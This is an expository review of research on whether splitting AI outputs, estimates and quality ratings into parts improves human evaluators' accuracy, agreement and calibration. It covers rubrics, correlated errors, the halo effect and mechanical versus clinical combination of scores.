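# When breaking an AI output into parts helps or harms human evaluators

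## Whole judgments and part-by-part judgments of AI outputs

An evaluator is a person who judges how good an AI output is, whether it is an answer to a question, a report or an argument for a decision. In a holistic judgment, the evaluator reads the whole output and gives it a single verdict, such as "correct" or seven out of ten. In a decomposed judgment, the evaluator breaks the output into claims, steps or qualities, gives each its own verdict, and combines those verdicts into one score or decision.

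Teachers marked essays both as a whole and part by part long before language models existed. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe how AI researchers adapted the part-by-part method from education. An overall score gives little idea of why a model succeeded or failed. A list of separate verdicts may help explain this, but it does not necessarily make the final verdict more accurate.

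### Who judges AI outputs, and what for

Developers use people's ratings and comparisons of a model's outputs to train the model toward what those people prefer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as reasons these judgments may be wrong. Random errors tend to cancel out over many judgments, but the model learns the mistakes that most evaluators share.

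Verdicts also determine a model's score on a test. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a clinical test from April 2026, uses conversations written by doctors and several levels of scoring by physicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 working inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 against the physicians' standard, while answers from doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

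Ordinary users also judge AI outputs when they decide whether to act on an answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users prefer fluent, agreeable outputs that inspire confidence, even when those outputs make them less sceptical. The danger is overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer or advice when it is wrong.

Human time is scarce, so developers often use another language model, called a machine judge, to evaluate outputs. Experiments with machine judges are plentiful and cheap, but they are evidence about people only by analogy. One machine judge also can't be used to validate another, because two models may agree with each other and both differ from what an expert would conclude. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on machine judges.

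### When the model knows more than the evaluator

An AI output is easiest to judge when the evaluator could have done the work. A layperson cannot reliably tell whether an AI's health advice is clinically appropriate. Specialists are better placed to judge, but they now have trouble too.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. Without AI help, a world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while an expert from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. The contributors supplied the solutions, and the researchers graded AI systems on whether their final answers matched. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could use the web and run its own code, got 49 of the 50 right.

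The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they looked closer and consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

These conditions were about as good as evaluators can hope for, since the problems had definite answers and the people who wrote them were available for questions. The first verdict was still wrong several times. These errors were caught because somebody followed up when the expert's answer and the model's didn't match. If both had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check. The grading also covered only final answers, so a correct number reached by faulty reasoning would have passed.

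Most AI outputs that matter to people are not numerical answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, where it is hard to specify what makes an output good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed, and they argue that an evaluator's approval of these outputs does not show that they are correct. Training on approval worsens the problem because it removes the errors that evaluators notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about AI systems that do safety research, but the same effect would occur wherever people train a model on their own approval.

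Their colleagues at AISI take the point further. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, depends on human judgment at every stage: choosing the training data, learning from preferences, auditing the finished system, overseeing it at work. Yet researchers have barely examined how people make these judgments. The paper names five bottlenecks:

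- biased and context-sensitive judgment
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning
- verification that the evaluator's expertise limits

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a companion workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds that psychologists have documented many of the relevant distortions for decades. For instance, irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, and an arbitrary starting number pulls their estimates toward it. Researchers have rarely applied that work to how people judge open-ended text.

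Splitting an output helps with some of these bottlenecks more than others. A short claim takes less attention to judge than a long report, and a specialist can judge only the claim that needs their expertise. Throughput may well suffer, since an output that needed one verdict may now need twenty. People with different values will still disagree, but about how much weight each criterion deserves.

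Still, splitting is central to most proposals for scalable oversight, meaning methods intended to let people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. AISI's agenda gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers hope that splitting can reduce such a hard judgment to easier ones that people can get right.

### A memo to a clinic

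An invented example will help to show what splitting involves. A clinic asks an AI model whether to buy a screening test for a disease. The model recommends the purchase in a short memo with these statements:

- 1% of the clinic's patients have the disease.
- The test detects 90% of cases.
- It wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients.
- It costs $20.
- Two nearby clinics use it.
- A positive result means that the patient very probably has the disease.

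Everything down to the two nearby clinics is true. The final statement does not follow from the figures above it, though it reads as if it does.

### Splitting, judging and combining

In decomposed judgment, the evaluator splits the output, judges each part and combines the verdicts. Any of these stages can go wrong even when the others go well.

One way to split an AI output is to cut the text into atomic claims, short statements such as "It costs $20" that each carry one piece of information and that someone can check separately. This is called claim-level evaluation, and FActScore is a well-known scoring method that uses it. Another way is to use a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, that the evaluator scores one by one. A rubric for the memo might give points for correct figures, a discussion of alternatives and clear writing. A criterion can measure how much of a quality is present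 or only whether a condition holds. Chen and colleagues use "atomic" only for the yes-or-no kind.

A list of parts to check can leave out what matters. An evaluator who checks the memo's prevalence, error rates, price and users will find nothing wrong, however well they judge each one, and will miss the inference on which the recommendation rests. A list may even make the evaluation worse by drawing attention away from whatever it omits. Chen and colleagues report that carelessly generated rubrics cut the accuracy of a machine judge, the 2024 model GPT-4o, from 55.6% to 42.9% on a test of judging.

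An emergent property is a quality of the whole that the verdicts on the listed parts do not determine. Coherence is the usual example. If someone shuffles a report's sentences, every claim may still be true, but the argument will no longer make sense. Whether a property is emergent depends on the list. An evaluator who adds the criterion "Does the conclusion follow from the figures?" turns a property of the whole memo into one more part to judge, but it is hard to think of such criteria beforehand.

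**Judging each part.** Narrowing the question does not always make it easier to answer. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three evaluators marked errors in text that AI systems had written from tables and other data. When the researchers compared error counts system by system, agreement about incorrect facts was high, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For misleading statements, the score was near zero or below. The researchers attribute this to subjectivity. Misleading impressions may also lack a definite location in the text, so that evaluators who all sense one mark different places.

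The verdicts on different criteria may also not be independent. Evaluators who like an output overall tend to score it higher on each criterion, so ten scores may be closer to one overall opinion than to ten separate ones. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this halo effect among the known weaknesses of rubrics.

**Combining.** A combination rule turns the verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole. Suppose an evaluator correctly accepts the memo's five true statements and rejects the sixth. Averaging gives the memo 83%, which seems high enough for the clinic to accept it. The weakest-link rule rejects the whole if any part fails, so the same verdicts would lead the clinic to reject the memo.

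Most rubrics add up weighted points. As *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes, this assumes that each criterion contributes independently and in proportion to its points. The physics test shows how the assumption can fail. One of the weaker systems, GLM 5.3, solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it, which is the reverse of what one would expect. Chandra and colleagues trace the gap largely to a set of linked problems in which GLM, with web access, made a sign error early on and carried it through the rest. One mistake cost it several problems. (They ran each system only once, so luck may have played a part as well.)

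Errors in combining the parts need separate treatment because rechecking the parts will not reveal them. Bowkis and colleagues make the same distinction for safety research, where every study may be correct within its stated uncertainty but the overall assessment may still be badly overconfident if the studies share an assumption that nobody took into account.

### Accuracy, agreement and calibration

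Telling whether splitting helps requires a measure of how good a verdict is, and three such measures are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how closely verdicts match the truth, when someone knows the truth independently. Agreement is how closely evaluators' verdicts match one another. Calibration is how closely an evaluator's stated confidence matches how often she is right. If she is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts she gives with 90% confidence are right.

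Take an AI output with ten claims and two evaluators, Ana and Ben.

| Claims | Truth | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | true | accepts | accepts |
| 5–8 | false | accepts | accepts |
| 9–10 | false | rejects | rejects |

Ana and Ben agree on all ten claims. Researchers usually correct such a figure for luck with Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, defines as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

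The two evaluators each accept 80% of the claims, so they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time by chance. They agree on every claim, so kappa is (1 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 1, the highest possible value. But their accuracy is 60%, and both approved the same four false claims.

Another evaluator, Carla, judges every claim correctly. She agrees with Ana on six of the ten claims, where chance would give 44% agreement, so kappa between them drops to about 0.29. By this measure, Carla looks unreliable even though she is the only accurate evaluator. James explains the general problem in terms of reliability and validity: agreement shows that people apply a scheme consistently, but they may do so because the guidelines are too simple or biased.

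If Ana and Ben are 90% confident in every verdict, they are also badly calibrated, because they are right only 60% of the time. If they stated 60% confidence every time, they would be perfectly calibrated but no more accurate. AISI asks whether giving more weight to confident verdicts and less to poorly calibrated evaluators would help. With only Ana and Ben, it would change nothing, because they are equally confident in every verdict and wrong about the same claims.

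Low agreement is still a problem. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated the overall quality of AI-written research plans, and the reliability of their ratings was negative, meaning that the scores did not consistently separate one plan from another. The paper suggests that future studies might score factual correctness, method, biological plausibility and coherence separately. This is sensible to try, but greater agreement among the experts would not show that their judgments were correct.

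### The condition for splitting to help

According to Bowkis and colleagues, splitting an output into parts is useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question how far this holds for the research tasks that concern them. In the clinic memo, this condition does not seem to be quite enough for a better verdict on the whole, because each fact is easy to check and an evaluator can get them all right without noticing the bad inference.

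Yang and colleagues also found direct evidence that experts can do worse with a list of criteria. They had 51 lawyers judge AI-written legal work generated at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers who compared two whole documents picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Scores from a rubric written by legal experts favored the higher-level document only 54.2% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Evaluating with the rubric also took more than twice as long.

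The result is striking but not conclusive. The lawyers who judged whole documents also compared two side by side, which may be easier than scoring one alone, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from judging the whole document. The researchers also made the better documents better in every respect at once. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, objects that real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are meant to catch those differences.

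## Splitting a quantity into components

Errors are easier to measure in numerical estimates than in a lawyer's judgment of a legal memo, because nobody can look up the right verdict on the memo. If someone guesses how many packs of film Americans used in a year, researchers can compare the guess with the published figure. Since the 1970s, they have used such questions to compare direct estimates with split ones, where people estimate several components that are then multiplied together.

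### Film, tobacco and postcards

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions. About half the students answered directly, and the others were given a list of components to estimate. For the number of packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970, the components were the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used, and the share of the film that was color. The people who wrote the components did not know the answers and tried to choose components that most people know something about.

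The study measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both have a ratio of 5, and a perfect guess has a ratio of 1. The three groups of students gave 13 comparisons between median ratios. Split estimates were better in 11, tied in one and very slightly worse in one. Nine of the differences were statistically significant.

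Splitting helped most on the questions the students knew least about. They could estimate the number of American families to within a factor of 1.4 with or without splitting. For pounds of tobacco produced, 64% of the direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards reading "Carefree Sugarless Gum" Philadelphia high schools sent in to a contest for a free rock concert. The answer was 66.5 million. In one group, splitting reduced the median error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which was still too large for the estimate to be useful.

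### When splitting made estimates worse

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that hard questions accounted for most of the benefit. They reanalyzed 15 problems, four from the 1975 study and eleven from MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Structuring knowledge retrieval* (1988). On nine, the answers had at least eight digits and people were very uncertain about them. Splitting reduced the error on all nine. On the six of these from the 1988 study, the typical error ratio fell from 99.3 to 3.0. Splitting had no overall effect on the other six problems, and on five of those it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

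They chose where to divide the problems after the data had been collected, so a new experiment was the better test. In it, 280 participants made 1,078 estimates across 10 problems. The ratios below are geometric means across participants.

| Quantity | True value | Direct error ratio | Split error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
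| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
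| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities, though the gain was statistically significant for only three: area, accidents and wheat. It hurt with three of the four small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong report a typical gain of roughly twentyfold on the large quantities, but they calculated it by subtracting one ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios, which seems more natural, gives a median improvement of about four times.

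However, the size of the answer is not really what matters. People's direct estimates of bank failures were worse than their direct estimates of *TV Guide*'s circulation, and splitting made both worse. The question about Argentine immigrants shows the problem most clearly. One component was the population of the United States, so splitting brought a very large number into a question about a small one, and participants' median estimate of that population was off by a factor of nearly two. Their estimates of each component also varied as widely as their direct estimates of the answer, and they then multiplied the component estimates together.

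Splitting also did little for precision, though it helped people avoid wild errors. Participants said how likely they were to be within 10% of the truth. Those who estimated directly expected to be that close 38.9% of the time but were only 10.9% of the time. Those who split the quantity expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%, so they were only slightly less overconfident.

### Why the errors add up

Logarithms make it easier to see when splitting should work. Suppose that a quantity is the product of three components. Define the log error of an estimate as the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value, so an estimate ten times too high has a log error of 1 and one ten times too low has a log error of −1. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log error of the product is the sum of the components' log errors:

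e = e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair:

Var(e) = Var(e₁) + Var(e₂) + Var(e₃) + 2[Cov(e₁, e₂) + Cov(e₁, e₃) + Cov(e₂, e₃)].

Suppose a direct estimate has a typical log error (standard deviation) of 1.0, so it is typically off by a factor of ten. The same quantity can be estimated by multiplying three components, each with a typical log error of 0.4, or a factor of 2.5. If the components' errors are independent, the covariances are zero and the variance of the product's log error is 3 × 0.4² = 0.48. The product's typical log error is then √0.48, about 0.69, or a factor of five, which is half the direct estimate's error factor.

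Now suppose that the errors correlate at 0.6, so that someone who overestimates one component tends to overestimate the others. A keen photographer might easily do this with the film question by overestimating how many families own cameras, how many of those cameras are Polaroids and how much film each owner uses. Each covariance is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, and the total variance is 0.48 + 6 × 0.096 = 1.056. The typical log error is about 1.03, slightly worse than the direct estimate, even though every component is much better known than the whole. In this example, splitting is less accurate than estimating directly once the correlation passes about 0.54.

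Looking up a single component can make an otherwise unreliable estimate usable. If one of the three components has no error, only two variances and one covariance remain, and the typical log error falls to about 0.72 even when the remaining two errors have a correlation of 0.6. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that the participants who misjudged the US population could have been given the correct figure.

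Correlated errors can also help the estimator. For example, the number of families is the population divided by the average family size. Division subtracts one log error from the other, so if someone overestimates both quantities, the errors partly cancel.

### Errors that point the same way

The calculation above assumes that estimates scatter around the truth. If people tend to err in one direction, the average errors compound, and asking more people doesn't reduce them. In an example from MacGregor and Armstrong, if two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. With three components, the product is 73% too high. In *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor also warns that splitting into factors is especially sensitive to correlated errors. He advises splitting only when people can estimate the components more accurately,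 or more confidently, than the target.

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people to give probability distributions for almanac quantities, either directly or by splitting each quantity into components. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants found the components easier to estimate, and the researchers gave them the US population. Splitting still did not significantly improve calibration or the accuracy of the participants' middle estimates. Direct estimates tended to be too low and split estimates too high. It made no difference whether the researchers supplied the components or the participants chose their own.

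This could explain why splitting worked so well for large quantities in the earlier experiments. People who have no feel for numbers in the tens of millions tend to guess too low. Estimating components such as percentages and packs per person lets them avoid that unfamiliar scale. Much of the gain may therefore come from removing a bias toward small answers, so splitting would help less where people don't have that bias.

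Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, tested splitting on more familiar questions. They surveyed 107 undergraduates about their habits, families and opinions, and had 58 graduate students estimate the results. One question was what share of the blue-eyed undergraduates had blue-eyed mothers. Some of the graduate students estimated this share directly. Others estimated how many undergraduates had blue-eyed mothers, and how common blue eyes were among those who did and those who did not. The researchers then used Bayes' theorem to calculate the share from these answers. Across 12 such pairs of traits, the calculated estimates were about as accurate as the direct ones. The components were no easier to judge than the target, so there was no reason to expect splitting to improve accuracy.

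Groups that discuss the components may catch some errors before multiplying them. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), 240 people worked in groups of four in online chatrooms. Groups told to split each question into smaller estimates made smaller errors than groups told to share and combine their initial guesses. The difference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a wide margin of uncertainty. In another experiment, all 160 people were told to split the questions, and those who worked in groups ended up with more accurate estimates than those who worked alone. The groups used more phrases like "too much" and "too little", which suggests that members were correcting one another's components.

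### Splitting a software project

Estimating how long a piece of work will take is closer to ordinary professional judgment. The estimator splits the work into tasks and adds their durations instead of multiplying them, so errors in the components distort the result less. If a project has four equal tasks and each estimate is typically 40% off, independent errors partly cancel and the total is typically 20% off. If all four errors go in the same direction, the total is still 40% off. Overlooking a task also biases the total downward, because its duration is left out.

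Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, had advanced programming students estimate their own working time for whole projects and for the subtasks. The students gave ranges as well as single figures. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outer 1% tails of their estimates, where about 2% should have fallen. Splitting the projects did not help, perhaps because people who forget what can go wrong with a project also forget it for the subtasks. Training in estimation did not help either, but a procedure that encouraged the students to set generous upper and lower limits did.

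Professionals did better with splitting in one small study. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen paid a consultancy to have seven teams estimate two real projects. Each team estimated one project as a whole (top-down) and the other task by task (bottom-up). The mean error was 45% top-down and 23% bottom-up for one project, and 55% and 31% for the other. However, only three or four teams used each method on each project, and the teams were more used to working bottom-up and had more time for it.

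Two of the top-down teams were exceptions. They remembered similar past projects and how long those had taken, and their estimates were each only 12% off, among the most accurate of all. Other top-down teams found no similar project, or found one but could not remember the hours. A direct estimate can evidently be very good when the estimator has seen nearly the same thing before.

Jørgensen's recordings of the discussions suggest another reason why splitting might help. Having to list the tasks made bottom-up teams study the specification more closely. They spent 49% of their discussion on understanding what the project required, against 31% for top-down teams.

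But the numbers that went into the sum were often guesses. In *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen went back to the same recordings and found that in about 80% of the discussions that produced a number, nobody explained where it came from. One pair added up their programming tasks and got 180 hours. The developer thought this was "very low", so they raised the figures until the total seemed right. An outsider who saw only the final list would not have known that the pair had changed the parts to fit their overall impression.

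### How many components

In the earlier example, three independent components with log errors of 0.4 gave a typical error of 0.69. Six components with the same errors would give 0.98, which would remove nearly all the benefit of splitting. The error of the product of n such components grows with the square root of n, so splitting further helps only if the new components can be estimated accurately enough to offset that growth.

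*Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines a different kind of split, in which a forecaster imagines several scenarios, estimates the quantity under each and weights the estimates by the scenarios' probabilities. A company might forecast its sales with and without a recession. Earlier analyses assumed that people would estimate each part equally well however many scenarios there were. The paper shows mathematically that, without this assumption, splitting may always help, never help, or help only near an optimal number of scenarios, depending on how the quality of the estimates changes with that number. A forecaster cannot tell from these results which case she is in.

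MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that when people rate their knowledge of a quantity as poor, a small group should estimate it both directly and by splitting it into factors. If the direct estimates are closer together, they suggest keeping the direct method. Their own data show that this test can pick the worse method. The middle half of the direct estimates of car accidents ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, a narrower range than the split estimates covered, so the test would have favored the direct method. But the direct estimates were close together because participants shared the mistake of guessing far too low. The true figure was 24.1 million, and splitting reduced the error more on this problem than on any other. (The published quartiles imply a split error ratio of at least 2.7, not the published 1.86, but the gain is very large either way.)

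### From estimating to evaluating

An evaluator must usually decide whether to believe an answer she has been given. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1990), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, came closest to this situation when they gave people a wrong answer to a factual question and asked whether it was too high or too low. After a tutorial on splitting a quantity into components, most participants could write their own components, but their accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, a marginally significant gain. Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that a false belief about one component could seriously bias a participant's judgment.

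Such checks can still catch gross errors. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the 1975 article originally misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure without question. Metropolitan Philadelphia had roughly five million residents at the time, so each resident would have had to write about 13,000 cards.

If these results carry over to AI outputs, splitting should help most when an evaluator could do little better than guess about the whole but can check the parts much more reliably, preferably by looking them up. It should help little, or do harm, when she has seen many similar outputs and knows how they turned out. She must also actually know the parts better than the whole, not just find them easier, since Henrion and colleagues' participants found their components easier and gained nothing. Her errors on different parts should also have separate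 causes. The halo effect could cause errors on several parts at once, so it may be safer to give the claims to several people who consult different references.

Some questions in an AI output have the same structure as these experiments. In the clinic memo, the chance that a patient with a positive result has the disease can be calculated from three of the stated figures with a known formula. It is 0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 8%, which shows that the memo's last statement is wrong.

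There is no formula for turning verdicts on the memo's claims into a verdict on whether the clinic should trust the whole memo, whereas the number of packs of film can be calculated by multiplying figures for families and cameras. In most of the experiments, the researchers supplied the right components and the right arithmetic. An evaluator has to find the parts that matter and decide how they affect one another, and none of these studies tested whether people can do that. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues expect that splitting could also help with explanations, recommendations and plans, but they leave this to future experiments.

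## Splitting a rating of quality into criteria

Psychologists usually can't check ratings of quality against a published figure, so they have measured agreement between raters more often than accuracy. They also measure stability, which is how closely a person's ratings match those they gave the same things weeks earlier. Most of this research concerns jobs, job applicants, talks and trainees, but an evaluator deciding whether to use a rubric faces the same choice between holistic and decomposed judgment.

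### Jobs, lectures and conference talks

Cornelius and Lyness (1980), in *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, had 115 people rate what their own jobs required on 13 scales. Under the holistic procedure, they rated the whole job on each scale. Under the split procedure, they rated each task in the job, and a formula turned the task ratings into job ratings. A mixed procedure also began with the tasks, but participants then rated the whole job themselves. They repeated the exercise three to eight weeks later.

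The formula produced the best agreement between people, but it was barely more stable than holistic rating. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.82 for the formula and 0.80 for holistic ratings. The formula and holistic ratings matched the ratings of supervisors and professional job analysts equally well. The mixed procedure did worst on every measure, with a correlation of only 0.60 between sessions.

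Lyness and Cornelius turned to ratings of work performance in 1982, and later writers have cited the 1980 and 1982 studies for opposite purposes. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, cites them as evidence that splitting helps. *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales* (2003) cites them for the view that holistic rating need not be more mentally taxing than decomposed rating. The 1980 results can support either reading, depending on the measure.

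Splitting did better in an experiment with videotaped lectures. Jako and Murphy (1990), in *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement*, compared three levels of splitting and found that it raised both agreement and accuracy. The gain in accuracy is less certain because, according to Vanhove (2011), in *Rating Accuracy and Cognitive Load Associated with the Distributional Assessment Model*, this experiment and several like it judged accuracy by how well people agreed with one another, although Jako and Murphy list the two as separate results. Vanhove's own experiment measured accuracy against an expert panel's scores. Some participants rated performance with a single number, and others estimated how often the person had performed at each level. The more detailed method improved agreement but brought the ratings only trivially closer to the experts'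 scores.

In the United States, the National Institutes of Health refused to score research proposals criterion by criterion, because nobody had compared that method with a single overall rating on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) compared the two at scientific conventions in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. People who attended the talks gave either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. In four of the six sessions, raters who used the criteria agreed with each other more than those who gave an overall rating, and the difference was significant in three. For posters, the difference went the same way but was not significant.

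The criterion ratings also varied less in 35 of 43 sessions. Averaging tends to reduce spread, since a talk with a 9 for clarity and a 3 for originality gets a 6. Less spread may mean less noise, but it may also mean that good and bad talks are harder to tell apart. Cho's experiment suggests that the second explanation is a real possibility. Participants scored six hypothetical jobs twice, two weeks apart, using anything from a single overall rating to twelve specific attributes. With more attributes, the scores changed less between the two scorings, though each further split helped less than the one before. But the correlation between the two scorings did not improve significantly, so participants were not clearly more consistent about which jobs were better.

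People still prefer to give overall ratings. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) had participants rate colleges in two experiments and job applicants in a third, and most preferred overall ratings each time. Participants also chose between the options in pairs. Their summed criterion ratings fitted these choices better than their overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. This comparison doesn't test whether the choices were right. The researchers suspected that people like overall ratings because they make it easier to count appealing considerations that should be ignored. Participants generally did distinguish more sharply between the most and least relevant information when they rated criteria separately.

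The difficulty of the parts may explain some of the mixed results. Sanchez and Levine (1994), in *The Impact of Raters' Cognition on Judgment Accuracy*, studied 86 people in three jobs and found that splitting generally improved their ratings when the tasks were less complex than the job as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues set a similar condition for splitting AI outputs.

### Averaging out the noise

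Several scores can beat one because random errors partly cancel. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that comes from real differences between the things people are rating. The rest is noise. Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, so that 0.4 of its variance is real and 0.6 is noise. If an evaluator scores five criteria that all reflect the same underlying quality, and her errors are independent, the average keeps the whole 0.4 but only a fifth of the noise, or 0.12. Its reliability is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.12), about 0.77. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the result for any number k of ratings with reliability r:

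reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Ten criteria would give 0.87, so the second five add much less than the first five did.

The criteria in a real rubric only partly reflect the same quality. For example, a report can be original but badly written. Including a criterion that has little to do with what matters can make the total a worse measure of quality. In *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) warn that an equally weighted total may predict job performance less well than one good test alone if the other scores predict it weakly and overlap heavily.

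### The halo effect

The errors must also be independent, but the halo effect makes them rise and fall together, because an evaluator's general impression affects every score. Saal (1980) describes Edward Thorndike's 1920 study of the effect as an early landmark in research on ratings.

In the example above, suppose that two-thirds of the noise in each score comes from such a general impression. The impression then accounts for 0.4 of the total variance, which leaves 0.2 for separate errors on each criterion.

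| Scores averaged | Variance from quality | Variance from impressions | Variance from separate errors | Share from quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Five scores from one evaluator | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 48% |
| One score from each of five evaluators | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 77% |

An evaluator who scores all five criteria herself gains very little, because her impression of the output is the same each time. Her scores will still look highly reliable, since any two of them correlate at 0.8, which gives a reliability of 0.95 under the Spearman-Brown formula.

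Giving each criterion to a different person restores the full benefit of splitting the rating if their impressions are independent. With AI outputs they may often not be, since fluent prose may impress all five raters.

High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect, since careful work is often good in several ways at once. But Govaerts, Van de Wiel and Schuwirth (2013) report in *Workplace-based assessment* that most assessors of medical trainees began to form a view of the trainee as soon as they started watching. Separate boxes on a form can't prevent an impression that forms before the assessor fills them in.

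### Letting a formula weigh the criteria

Once each criterion has a score, a person can combine the scores in her head or with a formula. Grove and Meehl call these the clinical and the mechanical method in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). Meijer and colleagues give the Apgar score for newborns as a simple example of the mechanical method. Medical staff give 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and skin color, then add up the points.

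Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons of the two methods in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* and found that formulas predicted better than trained professionals. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that the formula does not even need good weights. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology applicants correlated at only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. A formula with statistically fitted weights for test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. One that weighted the three equally reached 0.48. (The committee's figure rests on just 23 of the 111 students, so the exact gap is uncertain.)

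Later research supports the general finding. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. As far as possible, they compared experts with formulas that used the same information. The formulas improved prediction of job performance by more than 50%.

Much of the advantage comes from applying the same weights to every report. Suppose an evaluator wants accuracy to count for 70% of a report's score and clarity for 30%. Report A gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and report B gets 6 and 9. With these weights, A wins by 7.8 to 6.9. If she likes B's prose so much that she reverses the weights for that report alone, B gets 8.1 and wins.

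Such shifts would do no harm if they reflected insight into the particular case, but Kuncel and colleagues report that the shifts usually don't. They also report that a formula built to imitate a person's past judgments tends to predict better than the person. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers were right about 74% of the firms, and the formulas that imitated them were right about 72%. When another researcher rescaled the financial figures and redid the analysis, most of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they imitated.

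People may also weigh the same criteria differently, which *Peer reviews of peer reviews* calls commensuration bias. In that study, evaluators scored reviews of scientific papers on four criteria and then overall. One person may care most about whether a review supports its points with evidence, and another about whether the feedback is constructive. They can agree on every criterion and still give different overall scores.

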